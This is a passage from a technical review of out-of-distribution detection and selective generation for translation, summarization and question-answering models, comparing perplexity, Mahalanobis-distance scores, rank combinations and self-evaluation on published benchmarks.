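| Test set | Word-sequence overlap | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Input logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 4.9% | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
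| News discussions, 2015 (development) | 5.1% | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test) | 4.6% | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Law | 7.7% | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| Medical | 4.3% | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Koran | 2.8% | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| IT | 4.0% | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Subtitles | 2.8% | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5% | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

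Perplexity scores below 0.5 on six of the nine sets. RMD does far better on every set except law, and replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4 gives similar results. Unlike in summarization, input RMD beats output RMD on eight of the nine sets, though only slightly. COMET and Prism, two separate models built to estimate translation quality, never score above 0.73, but there is no reason to expect them to detect a change of source.

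No method detects the legal text. The highest AUROC, including those of the output scores, is 0.511. Input RMD has an AUROC of 0.389, which means that legal sentences usually looked more typical of the training data than the ordinary test sentences did. Ren and colleagues explain this by word overlap. About 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal text also occur in the training sample, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. On the combined measure, the legal text scores 7.7%, close to the 8.3% for the held-out sentences.

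The other rows support this explanation. RMD reaches at least 0.94 on the three sets with less than 3% overlap, and 0.80 to 0.87 on the three WMT sets, which have about 5%. The model also translates the legal text better than any other test set, so a detector that accepts it makes no mistake in practice. The legal text seems to count as OOD mainly because it comes from a dataset with a different name.

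### Grading near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

An AUROC compares one OOD dataset with the ID data, so it can't show whether a score places near-OOD datasets closer to the ID data than far-OOD ones. Ren and colleagues plotted the scores for summarization. RMD placed both near-OOD news datasets between xsum, the ID dataset, and the far-OOD datasets. With logistic regression, the near-OOD and far-OOD scores largely overlapped.

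A likely reason is that logistic regression relies on the features that most easily separate xsum from the background, while RMD also depends on how far an input lies from xsum in other respects. Suppose embeddings have two independent features. The first marks BBC style and averages 0 in xsum and 4 in the background, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The second separates news from conversation. It averages 0 in both datasets, but its standard deviation is 1 in xsum and 3 in the background.

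| Input | Features | MD | Background MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article | (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| CNN article | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Reddit story | (4, 6) | 52 | 4 | 48 |

Logistic regression gives the second feature no weight because that feature's average is the same in both groups, so the CNN article and the Reddit story get the same score. RMD ranks the Reddit story as much less familiar than the CNN article, because a value of 6 is extreme for the training data but only two standard deviations from the background average. This difference matters because the system should still summarize CNN articles when it can do so well.

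### An independent study of T5, BART and mBART

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested the plain Mahalanobis distance, without a background collection, on three other encoder–decoder models: mBART for translation, BART for summarization and T5 for question answering. Their OOD inputs came from other datasets, from another language, or from shuffling the words of ID inputs.

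The table compares the AUROC of the encoder distance and a score based on the average probability per output token, which is closely related to perplexity.

| Task and ID data | OOD inputs | Token probability | Encoder MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English–German | shuffled words | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Translation, English–German | French sentences | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Translation, English–German | Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.75 |
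| Translation, English–Russian | shuffled words | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English–Russian | French sentences | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Translation, English–Russian | audiobook transcripts | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Translation, English–Russian | Reddit comments | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Summarization, BBC news | film reviews | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Summarization, film reviews | BBC news | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Questions in English (RuBQ) | questions in Russian | 0.41 | 1.00 |
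| Questions in English (RuBQ) | another question set (Mintaka) | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The French sentences show how a generator can be confident about an input it can't handle. The English–German model often copied them unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty of one copied sentence was 0.05 when measured by output probability and 0.97 when measured by encoder distance. T5 instead produced meaningless fragments of words when asked in Russian for the capital of Romania, though it correctly answered Bucharest when asked in English.

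The distance also usually outperformed ensembles of five networks, with much less computation. In one translation test, generating the outputs and computing the distance took 152 seconds, compared with 9,533 seconds for an ensemble.

The English–Russian model is the main exception, because token probability was better than the encoder distance on three of its four OOD sets. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that the distance beat every ensemble on the audiobook transcripts for both language pairs, but their results for English–Russian are 0.86 for the distance and 0.97 for the best ensemble. A variant of the distance that first reduces the number of dimensions did reach 1.00.

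Many of these OOD inputs, such as shuffled words and foreign languages, are easy to recognize. On Reddit comments, which are ordinary English, the distance reached only 0.75 and 0.72. This is consistent with the experiments by Ren and colleagues, where input MD did poorly on near-OOD data. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test whether RMD would do better than MD.

### A later repeat and a decoder-only model

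Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated most of the original experiments. They left out ForumSum, which has since been retracted, and trained their own translation model.

| Test | Score | AUROC, Ren and colleagues | AUROC, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | perplexity | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| CNN/DailyMail | output MD | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| CNN/DailyMail | output RMD | 0.958 | 0.934 |
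| CNN/DailyMail | output logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Law | input RMD | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| IT | perplexity | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | perplexity | 0.359 | 0.913 |

Hofmann and colleagues reproduced the results for perplexity, RMD and logistic regression on CNN/DailyMail, as well as the failure of RMD on legal text. Output MD performed much worse in their replication than in the original study. One possible reason is that they appear to have fitted its Gaussian to model-generated texts, whereas Ren and colleagues used reference summaries.

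Perplexity did far better in translation than it had in the original experiments. Hofmann and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the next word helps flag unfamiliar inputs in translation because a source sentence allows few correct translations, whereas an article allows many good summaries. That may explain why perplexity worked better for translation than for summarization in their own tests, but not why the two studies disagree about translation. They trained their translation model for 100,000 steps, while the original was trained for 2 million steps with a different optimizer. These differences may have affected the models' confidence on unfamiliar sentences. Input RMD still had a higher average AUROC than perplexity over the eight translation sets, 0.79 against 0.72.

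Hofmann and colleagues also identify a weakness in averaging token vectors. Suppose each ID text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each OOD text has two tokens, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text averages to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns several weighted averages that emphasize different tokens. On CNN/DailyMail inputs, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.690 for MD. Neither method used background data for training, but Hofmann and colleagues used C4 to choose AP-OOD's settings.

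Ren and colleagues expected their approach to also work for decoder-only models, which process input and output in a single network and underlie most chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, on five kinds of text, including company reports, clinical notes and tweets. The average AUROC was 0.867 for AP-OOD, 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for MD. On posts from the forum 4chan, MD scored only 0.353.

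The task was easier for perplexity here than in summarization. Pythia generated no output, so perplexity measured how improbable the input itself was under the model, which is close to checking whether the input resembles the training data. The test didn't include RMD, and results from a model with 160 million parameters may not apply to much larger ones.

Researchers have since adapted both kinds of score to larger models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual conversations. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that averaged embeddings may be useless for such models, and instead computes the Mahalanobis distance or relative Mahalanobis distance for each generated token and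 averages the results. It fits the training Gaussian only to tokens from high-quality answers, so the distance measures how much a new answer differs from good ones rather than whether its input is unfamiliar.

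## Ren et al. (2023): plotting quality against abstention

A system with a good OOD detector could refuse every input the detector flags. Ren and colleagues call this the most conservative option, and it would throw away a lot of good text. To see how much, they measured the quality of their model's translations on each test set using BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1.

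| Test set | Average BLEURT |
|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 | 0.731 |
| Held-out sentences from the training source | 0.674 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test) | 0.671 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development) | 0.664 |
| Medical | 0.643 |
| IT | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.491 |

Suppose the ten sets supply equal numbers of sentences. A perfect OOD detector would keep only the held-out sentences, so the system would refuse 90% of its inputs and average 0.674 in quality. If the system instead refused only the four worst sets, it would refuse 40% and average 0.694. Ren and colleagues therefore try to predict the quality of each text, regardless of where its input comes from, and refuse the texts with the lowest predictions. They call this selective generation. In a product, refusing might mean hiding the text or switching off the summary feature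 for that page.

Quality is harder to measure for summaries. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. References are one sentence long in xsum but several in CNN/DailyMail, so a good one-sentence summary of a CNN article gets a low score. Ren and colleagues reported ROUGE-1 but relied mainly on human ratings of 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, based on how informative, faithful and fluent it was, and Ren and colleagues divided the median by 5.

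| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| xsum (BBC, in-distribution) | 0.474 | 0.698 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.226 | 0.624 |
| Reddit stories | 0.140 | 0.450 |
| SAMSum (conversations) | 0.210 | 0.376 |

The CNN/DailyMail summaries scored less than half as high as the BBC ones on ROUGE-1, but about nine tenths as high with human raters. The raters also ranked the last two datasets in the opposite order from ROUGE-1. However, the three ratings of a summary had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale, and this noise limits how closely any score can match them.

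### A curve from six summaries

Suppose a model trained on BBC news writes six summaries, with the invented ratings below. Rank 1 is the summary with the lowest perplexity or lowest RMD, which the system treats as most reliable.

| Summary | Source | Rating | Perplexity rank | RMD rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BBC | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | BBC | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | CNN | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
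| D | CNN | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| E | Reddit | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| F | chat | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The selective-generation curve gives the average quality of the texts that the system still shows at each abstention rate. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) writes it out for n texts. At abstention rate α, the system refuses the k texts with the highest uncertainty, where k is αn rounded down, and

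Q(α) = (sum of the ratings of the remaining texts) / (n − k)

| Abstention rate | Perplexity | RMD | Sum of ranks | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1/6 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 2/6 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 3/6 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4/6 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 5/6 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A good curve rises early. The perplexity curve stays low because the model gave F, the worst summary, low perplexity, so F remains until the system refuses four of the six. RMD removes F first but doesn't separate the good BBC summary from the mediocre one, so its curve drops at the end. The sum of ranks makes only one mistake, refusing E before F.

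Ren and colleagues named this the Quality vs Abstention curve. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave it its present name, the selective-generation curve, and used the area under it as a measure, called Selective-AUC.

### Earlier rejection curves

Ren and colleagues credit two earlier studies with similar curves. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, plotted the quality of German–English translations against the share of sentences kept. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by the word sequences they share with a reference. Their uncertainty score, BLEUVar, measures how much the translations of a sentence differ between Monte Carlo dropout runs. Keeping the most certain fifth of the German sentences gave a BLEU of 42.9, compared with 32.1 for a random fifth. Keeping the shortest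 fifth gave 29.6, so BLEUVar measures more than sentence length.

Xiao and colleagues then mixed 3,000 Dutch sentences with the 3,000 German ones. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, but the model could not translate it. The BLEUVar curve nearly matched the curve for German alone over the more certain half of this mixture, so most of the Dutch sentences must have been in the less certain half.

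Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, drew a rejection curve for translation and speech recognition that treats refused texts differently. They replaced each one with its reference instead of removing it, which suits a service where a human translator takes over the refused sentences. If the system refuses half of the six summaries by the sum of ranks, the remaining ones average 4.0. Replacing the refused ones with references rated 5 gives an average of 4.5 over all six. If q* is the quality of a reference, then

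shortfall after replacement = (1 − α) · (q* − Q(α))

This is the counterpart of generalized risk, which multiplies selective risk by coverage. The difference matters when comparing scores. Malinin and Gales summarized their curves with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

PRR = (area for the score − area for random refusal) / (area for a perfect ranking − area for random refusal)

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and random refusal has a PRR of 0. In the example, when the system removes refused summaries, perplexity has a PRR of 0.77 and RMD has 0.59. When it replaces them with references, perplexity has 0.63 and RMD has 0.78. The order reverses because of summary B, which alone determines the last point on RMD's removal curve but is one of six texts on the replacement curve.

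Later studies, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), also use the name PRR for the removal version, so PRRs from different studies may not be comparable. The normalization itself is useful because, as *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) points out, many measures of selective generation mix the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the model.

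Malinin and Gales reached a PRR of 66% to 72% on speech but only 46% on English–German translation and 39% on English–French. They attributed part of the difference to BLEU, which can give a good translation a low score because it shares few words with the reference. A model that is rightly confident in such a translation then looks overconfident. They suggested human assessment as a better but more expensive test, and Ren and colleagues adopted it for summaries.

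### How well each score predicts quality

Ren and colleagues first measured each score with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. The six summaries make 15 pairs. D and E have the same rating, which leaves 14 pairs to compare. Perplexity orders 10 of them correctly and 4 wrongly, so its τ is 6/14, or 0.43. RMD has a τ of 0.71, although its removal curve has the lower PRR, because τ counts every pair equally wherever it occurs in the ranking. (Statistical software adjusts for ties in slightly different ways.)

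The table gives τ between each score and the human ratings, with signs arranged so that higher is better. The last column pools all 400 summaries.

| Score | xsum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| NLI score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
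| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output logistic regression | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression on perplexity and both RMDs | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On xsum, perplexity has a τ of 0.256, so it orders roughly 63% of the pairs correctly. On SAMSum, its τ is 0.068. With 100 summaries, chance alone moves τ by about 0.07, so perplexity had no detectable relation to quality on either far-OOD dataset. The drop from xsum to SAMSum is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

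The evidence for such a decline is weaker in translation. The τ between perplexity and BLEURT was 0.309 on held-out sentences and about 0.22 on the medical, Koran, IT and subtitle sets, but it was above 0.309 on the other five OOD sets, including the Reddit comments.

### Two ways to combine the scores

Ren and colleagues found that perplexity and RMD make different mistakes. They compare this with work on classifiers, where softmax probabilities reflect ambiguity in the input and distance from the training data reflects a lack of similar examples. A text can be risky for either reason.

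Their simpler method adds percentile ranks. The percentile rank of a score x among N texts is

PR(x) = 100 · (rank of x) / N

and the combined score is PR(perplexity) + PR(RMD). Ranks put the two scores on the same scale, and the method needs no quality labels. The sum of ranks in the six-summary example is the same thing without the factor of 100/N. The other method is a linear regression that predicts ROUGE-1 or BLEURT from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues fitted it on a random 10% of the data and tested it on the rest and on the human ratings.

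On the pooled summaries, τ is 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for output RMD, 0.415 for the rank sum and 0.422 for the regression. A pooled τ can vary by about 0.03 by chance, so the last two are effectively tied. In translation, the pooled τ with BLEURT is 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for input RMD, 0.361 for their rank sum and 0.352 for the regression.

The output logistic regression detects CNN/DailyMail articles better than RMD does but predicts quality much worse. Its scores for near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely overlap, so they don't separate the decent summaries of CNN articles from the poor summaries of conversations.

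### The curves and the order of refusal

The combined scores gave the highest average quality in both tasks at almost every abstention rate. The table shows the area under each curve. The RMD rows and the rank sum use output RMD for summaries and input RMD for translation.

| Score | Summaries, human ratings | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.627 |
| RMD | 0.474 | 0.623 |
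| NLI score | 0.469 | – |
| COMET | – | 0.644 |
| Rank sum | 0.478 | 0.647 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.645 |

These areas are only comparable within a column. The four sets of summaries have an average rating of 0.537 before any abstention, so a curve that rose over the whole range would have an area above 0.537. Ren and colleagues presumably stopped the calculation short of full abstention. The rank sum's lead over COMET is tiny, but unlike COMET, it doesn't require a separate model.

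For summaries, RMD alone beats perplexity at almost every abstention rate. For translations, perplexity is better up to an abstention rate of about 0.65, and RMD is better beyond it. Ren and colleagues conclude that RMD is better at refusing far-OOD inputs and perplexity at refusing near-OOD ones. That is hard to reconcile with the translation curve, because RMD refuses far-OOD inputs first, so its advantage should appear at low abstention rates.

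The detection results suggest another reason. The model's translations of IT texts and subtitles mostly had lower perplexity than its translations of held-out sentences, although their quality was worse. A system that keeps only the one-third of texts with the lowest perplexity will therefore keep many of these confident but poor translations. A system that uses RMD instead rejects most of them and keeps the legal sentences, which the model translates best.

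Ren and colleagues also plotted how many texts from each dataset remain as the abstention rate rises, when texts are removed by rank sum. The Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations disappear first. Nearly all the summaries of BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles remain until the abstention rate passes 0.3, and the BBC ones last longest. In translation, the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles go first, and the legal and held-out sentences last. This order broadly follows the average quality of each dataset. Within CNN/DailyMail, the three summaries that would be removed first include the two that read "All images are copyrighted".

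### Judging texts or recognizing datasets

The survival plot also raises a doubt about the pooled results. A filter that only identified which dataset a text came from could abstain on all the Reddit and SAMSum texts. If the four datasets contributed equal numbers of texts, this filter would raise the average human rating from 0.537 to 0.661 by abstaining on half the texts, without assessing any individual summary.

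Output RMD has a τ of only 0.053 on xsum, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its pooled τ of 0.385 is much higher because 60,000 of the 79,800 pairs among the 400 summaries compare texts from different datasets. The pooled τ is approximately a weighted average:

pooled τ ≈ 0.25 · (average τ within datasets) + 0.75 · (τ between datasets)

The average τ within datasets is 0.19 for output RMD and 0.15 for perplexity. This difference accounts for only about 0.01 of output RMD's pooled lead of 0.085, so almost nine tenths of the lead comes from telling datasets apart. For input RMD, the average within datasets is just 0.03, so nearly all of its pooled τ also comes from telling datasets apart.

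Output RMD carries some information about individual texts. Its τ is 0.177 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.214 on Reddit stories and 0.314 on SAMSum. The rank sum also improves on perplexity within all three OOD datasets, and about a fifth of its lead over perplexity on the pooled data comes from within datasets. But on xsum, the rank sum is no better than perplexity (0.250 against 0.256).

In translation, the rank sum's entire gain over perplexity comes from telling datasets apart. Within a dataset, both have an average τ of 0.30 across the ten sets. The rank sum does worse than perplexity on the Koran set (0.161 against 0.222) and the IT set (0.154 against 0.225).

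Telling sources apart helps a system that receives texts from several of them, but how much it helps depends on the mix. Three quarters of the rated summaries and nine tenths of the translation sets were OOD. If 91% of the articles came from the BBC and 3% from each of the other sources, only 17% of pairs would compare different datasets, so RMD's pooled advantage would shrink and the crossover at 0.65 would move.

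Later experiments with one dataset at a time support this reading. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* tested two decoder-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On most datasets, the Mahalanobis distance and RMD of averaged embeddings had a PRR close to zero or below it. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and even there the probability of the whole answer did better. These models differ from PEGASUS in other ways, so the absence of a mixture may not be the only cause of the poor results. For example, perplexity had a PRR of −0.384 for Llama on xsum when quality was measured by overlap with the reference.

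### Scoring a text that has just arrived

Ren and colleagues trained the regression on a sample of the same mixture they tested it on, so its training data included texts from the OOD sources with their quality scores. The rank sum did nearly as well without any quality labels, which suggests that fitting explains little of the gain in this test. But this result doesn't show how well the regression would do on a source missing from its training data.

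*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods* did run such a test, using a regression on token-level distances and answer probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the regression's PRR was 0.353 when the training data came from the same dataset and 0.122 when they came from others. Answer probability alone scored 0.277. With the same change in training data, a hybrid score fell only from 0.308 to 0.283. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe this hybrid as a rank-based combination, so it is related to the rank sum.

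The rank sum has a different practical problem, which is that a new text has no percentile rank until the system compares it with a pool of other texts, and the choice of pool can change the decision. In the six-summary example, C has a rank sum of 5 and B has 6, so the system trusts C more. Suppose two more BBC articles join the pool, with RMDs between those of B and C and higher perplexities than either. C's RMD rank moves from 3 to 5 and its sum rises to 7, while B's sum stays at 6, so the system now trusts B more.

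A fixed reference pool avoids this, and Agnimo and colleagues reserve 1,000 queries per dataset for scores that need fitting or statistics of this kind. But the pool has to include varied texts. If it contained only BBC articles, a CNN article and a chat might both have a higher RMD than anything in it. Both would then rank at 100, and the ranks would no longer separate near-OOD from far-OOD texts, which is the distinction that makes RMD useful here.

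### Comparison with the optimal weighted sum

The regression resembles the optimal rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived for classifiers, which adds a weighted chance of error to a weighted density ratio. Perplexity replaces the chance of error, and RMD replaces the density ratio. However, RMD is a constant plus twice the logarithm of a density ratio, and the logarithm changes how much an input's unfamiliarity counts. The table uses the weight of 0.1 from the earlier pet example and omits the constant.

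| Density ratio | Added to the optimal sum | Added to RMD | Chance that the input is OOD, if half of all inputs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | −9.2 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 99% |

In the optimal sum, a ratio below 0.1 has little effect, and an input still needs a high enough chance of a correct label. In the regression, each tenfold drop in the ratio improves the score by the same amount, so a text with a very typical input can be accepted despite high perplexity. The rank sum doesn't depend on the scale, so ranking the ratio instead of its logarithm would give the same result.

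The logarithm is not simply a mistake, because Ren and colleagues have a different goal. To get the highest average quality at a given abstention rate, a system should refuse the texts with the lowest expected quality. An unfamiliar input then counts against a text only as far as it makes poor quality more likely:

expected quality = P(ID) · (expected quality if ID) + P(OOD) · (expected quality if OOD)

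Here P(ID) and P(OOD) are the probabilities that the input is ID or OOD, given its density ratio. P(OOD) is an S-shaped function of the log of this ratio, as the last column of the table shows. A linear function of RMD approximates the middle of that curve well but the ends badly.

Narasimhan and colleagues also treat refusals differently, with no penalty for refusing an OOD input and a fixed penalty for answering one, however good the answer. On the selective-generation curve, every refusal adds the same amount to the abstention rate, and a good text raises the average quality whatever its source. If the legal dataset counts as OOD, a correct translation of a legal sentence is therefore penalized under the SCOD rule, but it is one of the best texts to keep on the selective-generation curve.

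## Asking a language model to judge its own answer

When Ren and colleagues moved on to large language models in December 2023, they stopped measuring distance from the training data. They explain in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* that the training data are too vast to describe with a fitted distribution, and that extracting embeddings from a large deployed system takes a lot of engineering. The probability of the generated text was easier to obtain, but earlier studies had found that it ranks open-ended answers poorly.

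Other researchers had found that large models are fairly well calibrated when they only have to produce one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or a "yes" or "no". Ren and colleagues therefore turn a free-text answer into multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

### Reducing an answer to one token

The full method has five steps:

1. Sample four answers to the question and drop any duplicates.
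2. List them as lettered options, add "None of the above", and ask the model to choose.
3. Pick the sampled answer whose letter has the highest probability.
4. Show the model the question again with only the chosen answer, and ask whether that answer is correct.
5. Take the probability of "Yes" in step 4 and subtract the probability of "None of the above" in step 2.

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "None of the above" has a probability of 0.3, the confidence score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The score can be negative, so it isn't a probability, but applying a threshold only requires that the scores rank the answers.

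The letter probabilities are good for comparing answers to the same question but poor for comparing different questions, which abstention requires. Suppose one of the four sampled answers is right and its letter gets a probability of 0.9. If two of them are right but worded differently, each may get only 0.45, even though the model is just as accurate on the subject. If all four are wrong, one still ranks first, possibly with a high probability. Adding "None of the above" as an option addresses the case where every answer is wrong. For the case where right answers split the probability, Ren and colleagues propose using the logarithm of the letter's probability, but a logarithm leaves the order unchanged, so it can't affect which answers the system refuses. The full method avoids this problem by discarding the letter's score after using it to pick an answer.

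Ren and colleagues evaluate the scores with two measures. Calibration-AUC is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by their scores, so despite its name it measures ranking rather than calibration. Selective-AUC is the area under the selective-generation curve, which here plots the accuracy of the answers still shown against the abstention rate.

The main test ran PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. A version of GPT-3 marked the answers; it predicts human judgements of truthfulness with 90–95% accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages. Accuracy differs between rows because each score also determines which of the four sampled answers is used.

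| Score | Accuracy | Calibration-AUC | Selective-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 | 39.8 | 33.6 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 52.8 | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| Letter probability | 58.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| "None of the above" | 58.1 | 72.6 | 56.6 |
| Yes-or-no question alone | 59.1 | 73.8 | 58.2 |
| Full method | 58.1 | 75.3 | 58.1 |

Sequence likelihood usually ranks wrong answers above right ones, probably because the model assigns high likelihood to popular misconceptions. Correcting for length only brings the ranking up to chance.

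Most of the improvement comes from adding "None of the above", which raises Calibration-AUC by 19 points and leaves accuracy almost unchanged. The yes-or-no question alone does about as well as the full method. The full method's Calibration-AUC is 1.5 points higher, but with 817 questions that difference could well be chance. When PaLM-2 first criticized and rewrote each sampled answer, the full method's accuracy rose to 64.5% and its Selective-AUC to 61.4, but its Calibration-AUC fell to 72.7.

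The results for GPT-3 are much weaker. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Ren and colleagues could not compute the "None of the above" score. The best remaining method was to have the model pick an answer by letter and then answer the yes-or-no question. It raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.2%, but its Calibration-AUC was 51.7, which is close to guessing.

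They also had PaLM-2 summarize 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The full method had an accuracy of 70.8%, a Calibration-AUC of 52.1 and a Selective-AUC of 57.6. Length-normalized likelihood had a slightly higher Calibration-AUC, at 53.2. Only a yes-or-no question that also showed the model the other candidate summaries scored clearly above chance, at 55.2. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-evaluation improves both accuracy and calibration here. The grading may hide some of the benefit, because the model that graded the summaries agreed with human raters only 71% of the time.

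### Why the area is smaller than the accuracy

The Selective-AUC figures seem inconsistent with the accuracies. If a score ranks answers at random, accuracy stays the same at every abstention rate, so the area under the curve should equal the accuracy. Length-normalized likelihood ranks TruthfulQA answers at random and has an accuracy of 52.8%, but its area is 42.2. The full method ranks well, so its area should be higher than its accuracy of 58.1%, but its area is also 58.1.

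The areas make sense if they were calculated only from 0% to 80% abstention. Dividing the area of 42.15 by the accuracy of 52.75 gives 0.80. Sequence likelihood on TL;DR also ranks at random, and dividing its area of 52.63 by its accuracy of 65.80 gives 0.80 again. Ren and colleagues don't state a range, so this is an inference, but leaving out the end of the curve would be sensible because only eight TruthfulQA answers would remain at 99% abstention.

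If the range is right, dividing an area by 0.8 gives the average accuracy of the answers still shown. For the full method, this is 72.6%, up from 58.1% at the start. Over this range, a perfect ranking of the same answers would have an area of 69.7 and a random ranking would have 46.5. The full method therefore achieves half of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

Comparing areas across models or papers can therefore mislead. The best GPT-3 method has a Selective-AUC of 58.5, slightly higher than the full method on PaLM-2. But the GPT-3 method's ranking is close to random, and its area is large only because GPT-3 started with a higher accuracy. Papers by the same group may also compute the area over different ranges. If the area for the translations in the original study of the curve covered an 80% range, their average quality would be 0.81, higher than the model achieved on any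 of the ten test sets.

### Self-verification against a cheaper score

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested the yes-or-no step in isolation on five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge and a version of TruthfulQA. Each model scored every option by its log-probability, either averaged over the option's tokens (LL-AVG) or summed (LL-SUM), and took the highest-scoring option as its answer. For self-verification, the model then judged whether the LL-AVG answer was true or false, and the probability of "True" was the confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this score in 2022 as P(True).

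Phalod uses the risk-coverage curve and AURC instead of the selective-generation curve. The AURC calculation adds an artificial starting point with a risk of 1, but on the 1,172 ARC questions this changes the result by less than 0.0005.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, LL-AVG | AUROC, self-verification | AUROC, LL-SUM | AURC, LL-AVG | AURC, self-verification | AURC, LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
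| ARC | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.233 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.472 | 0.298 | 0.273 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.410 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.416 | 0.371 | 0.266 |

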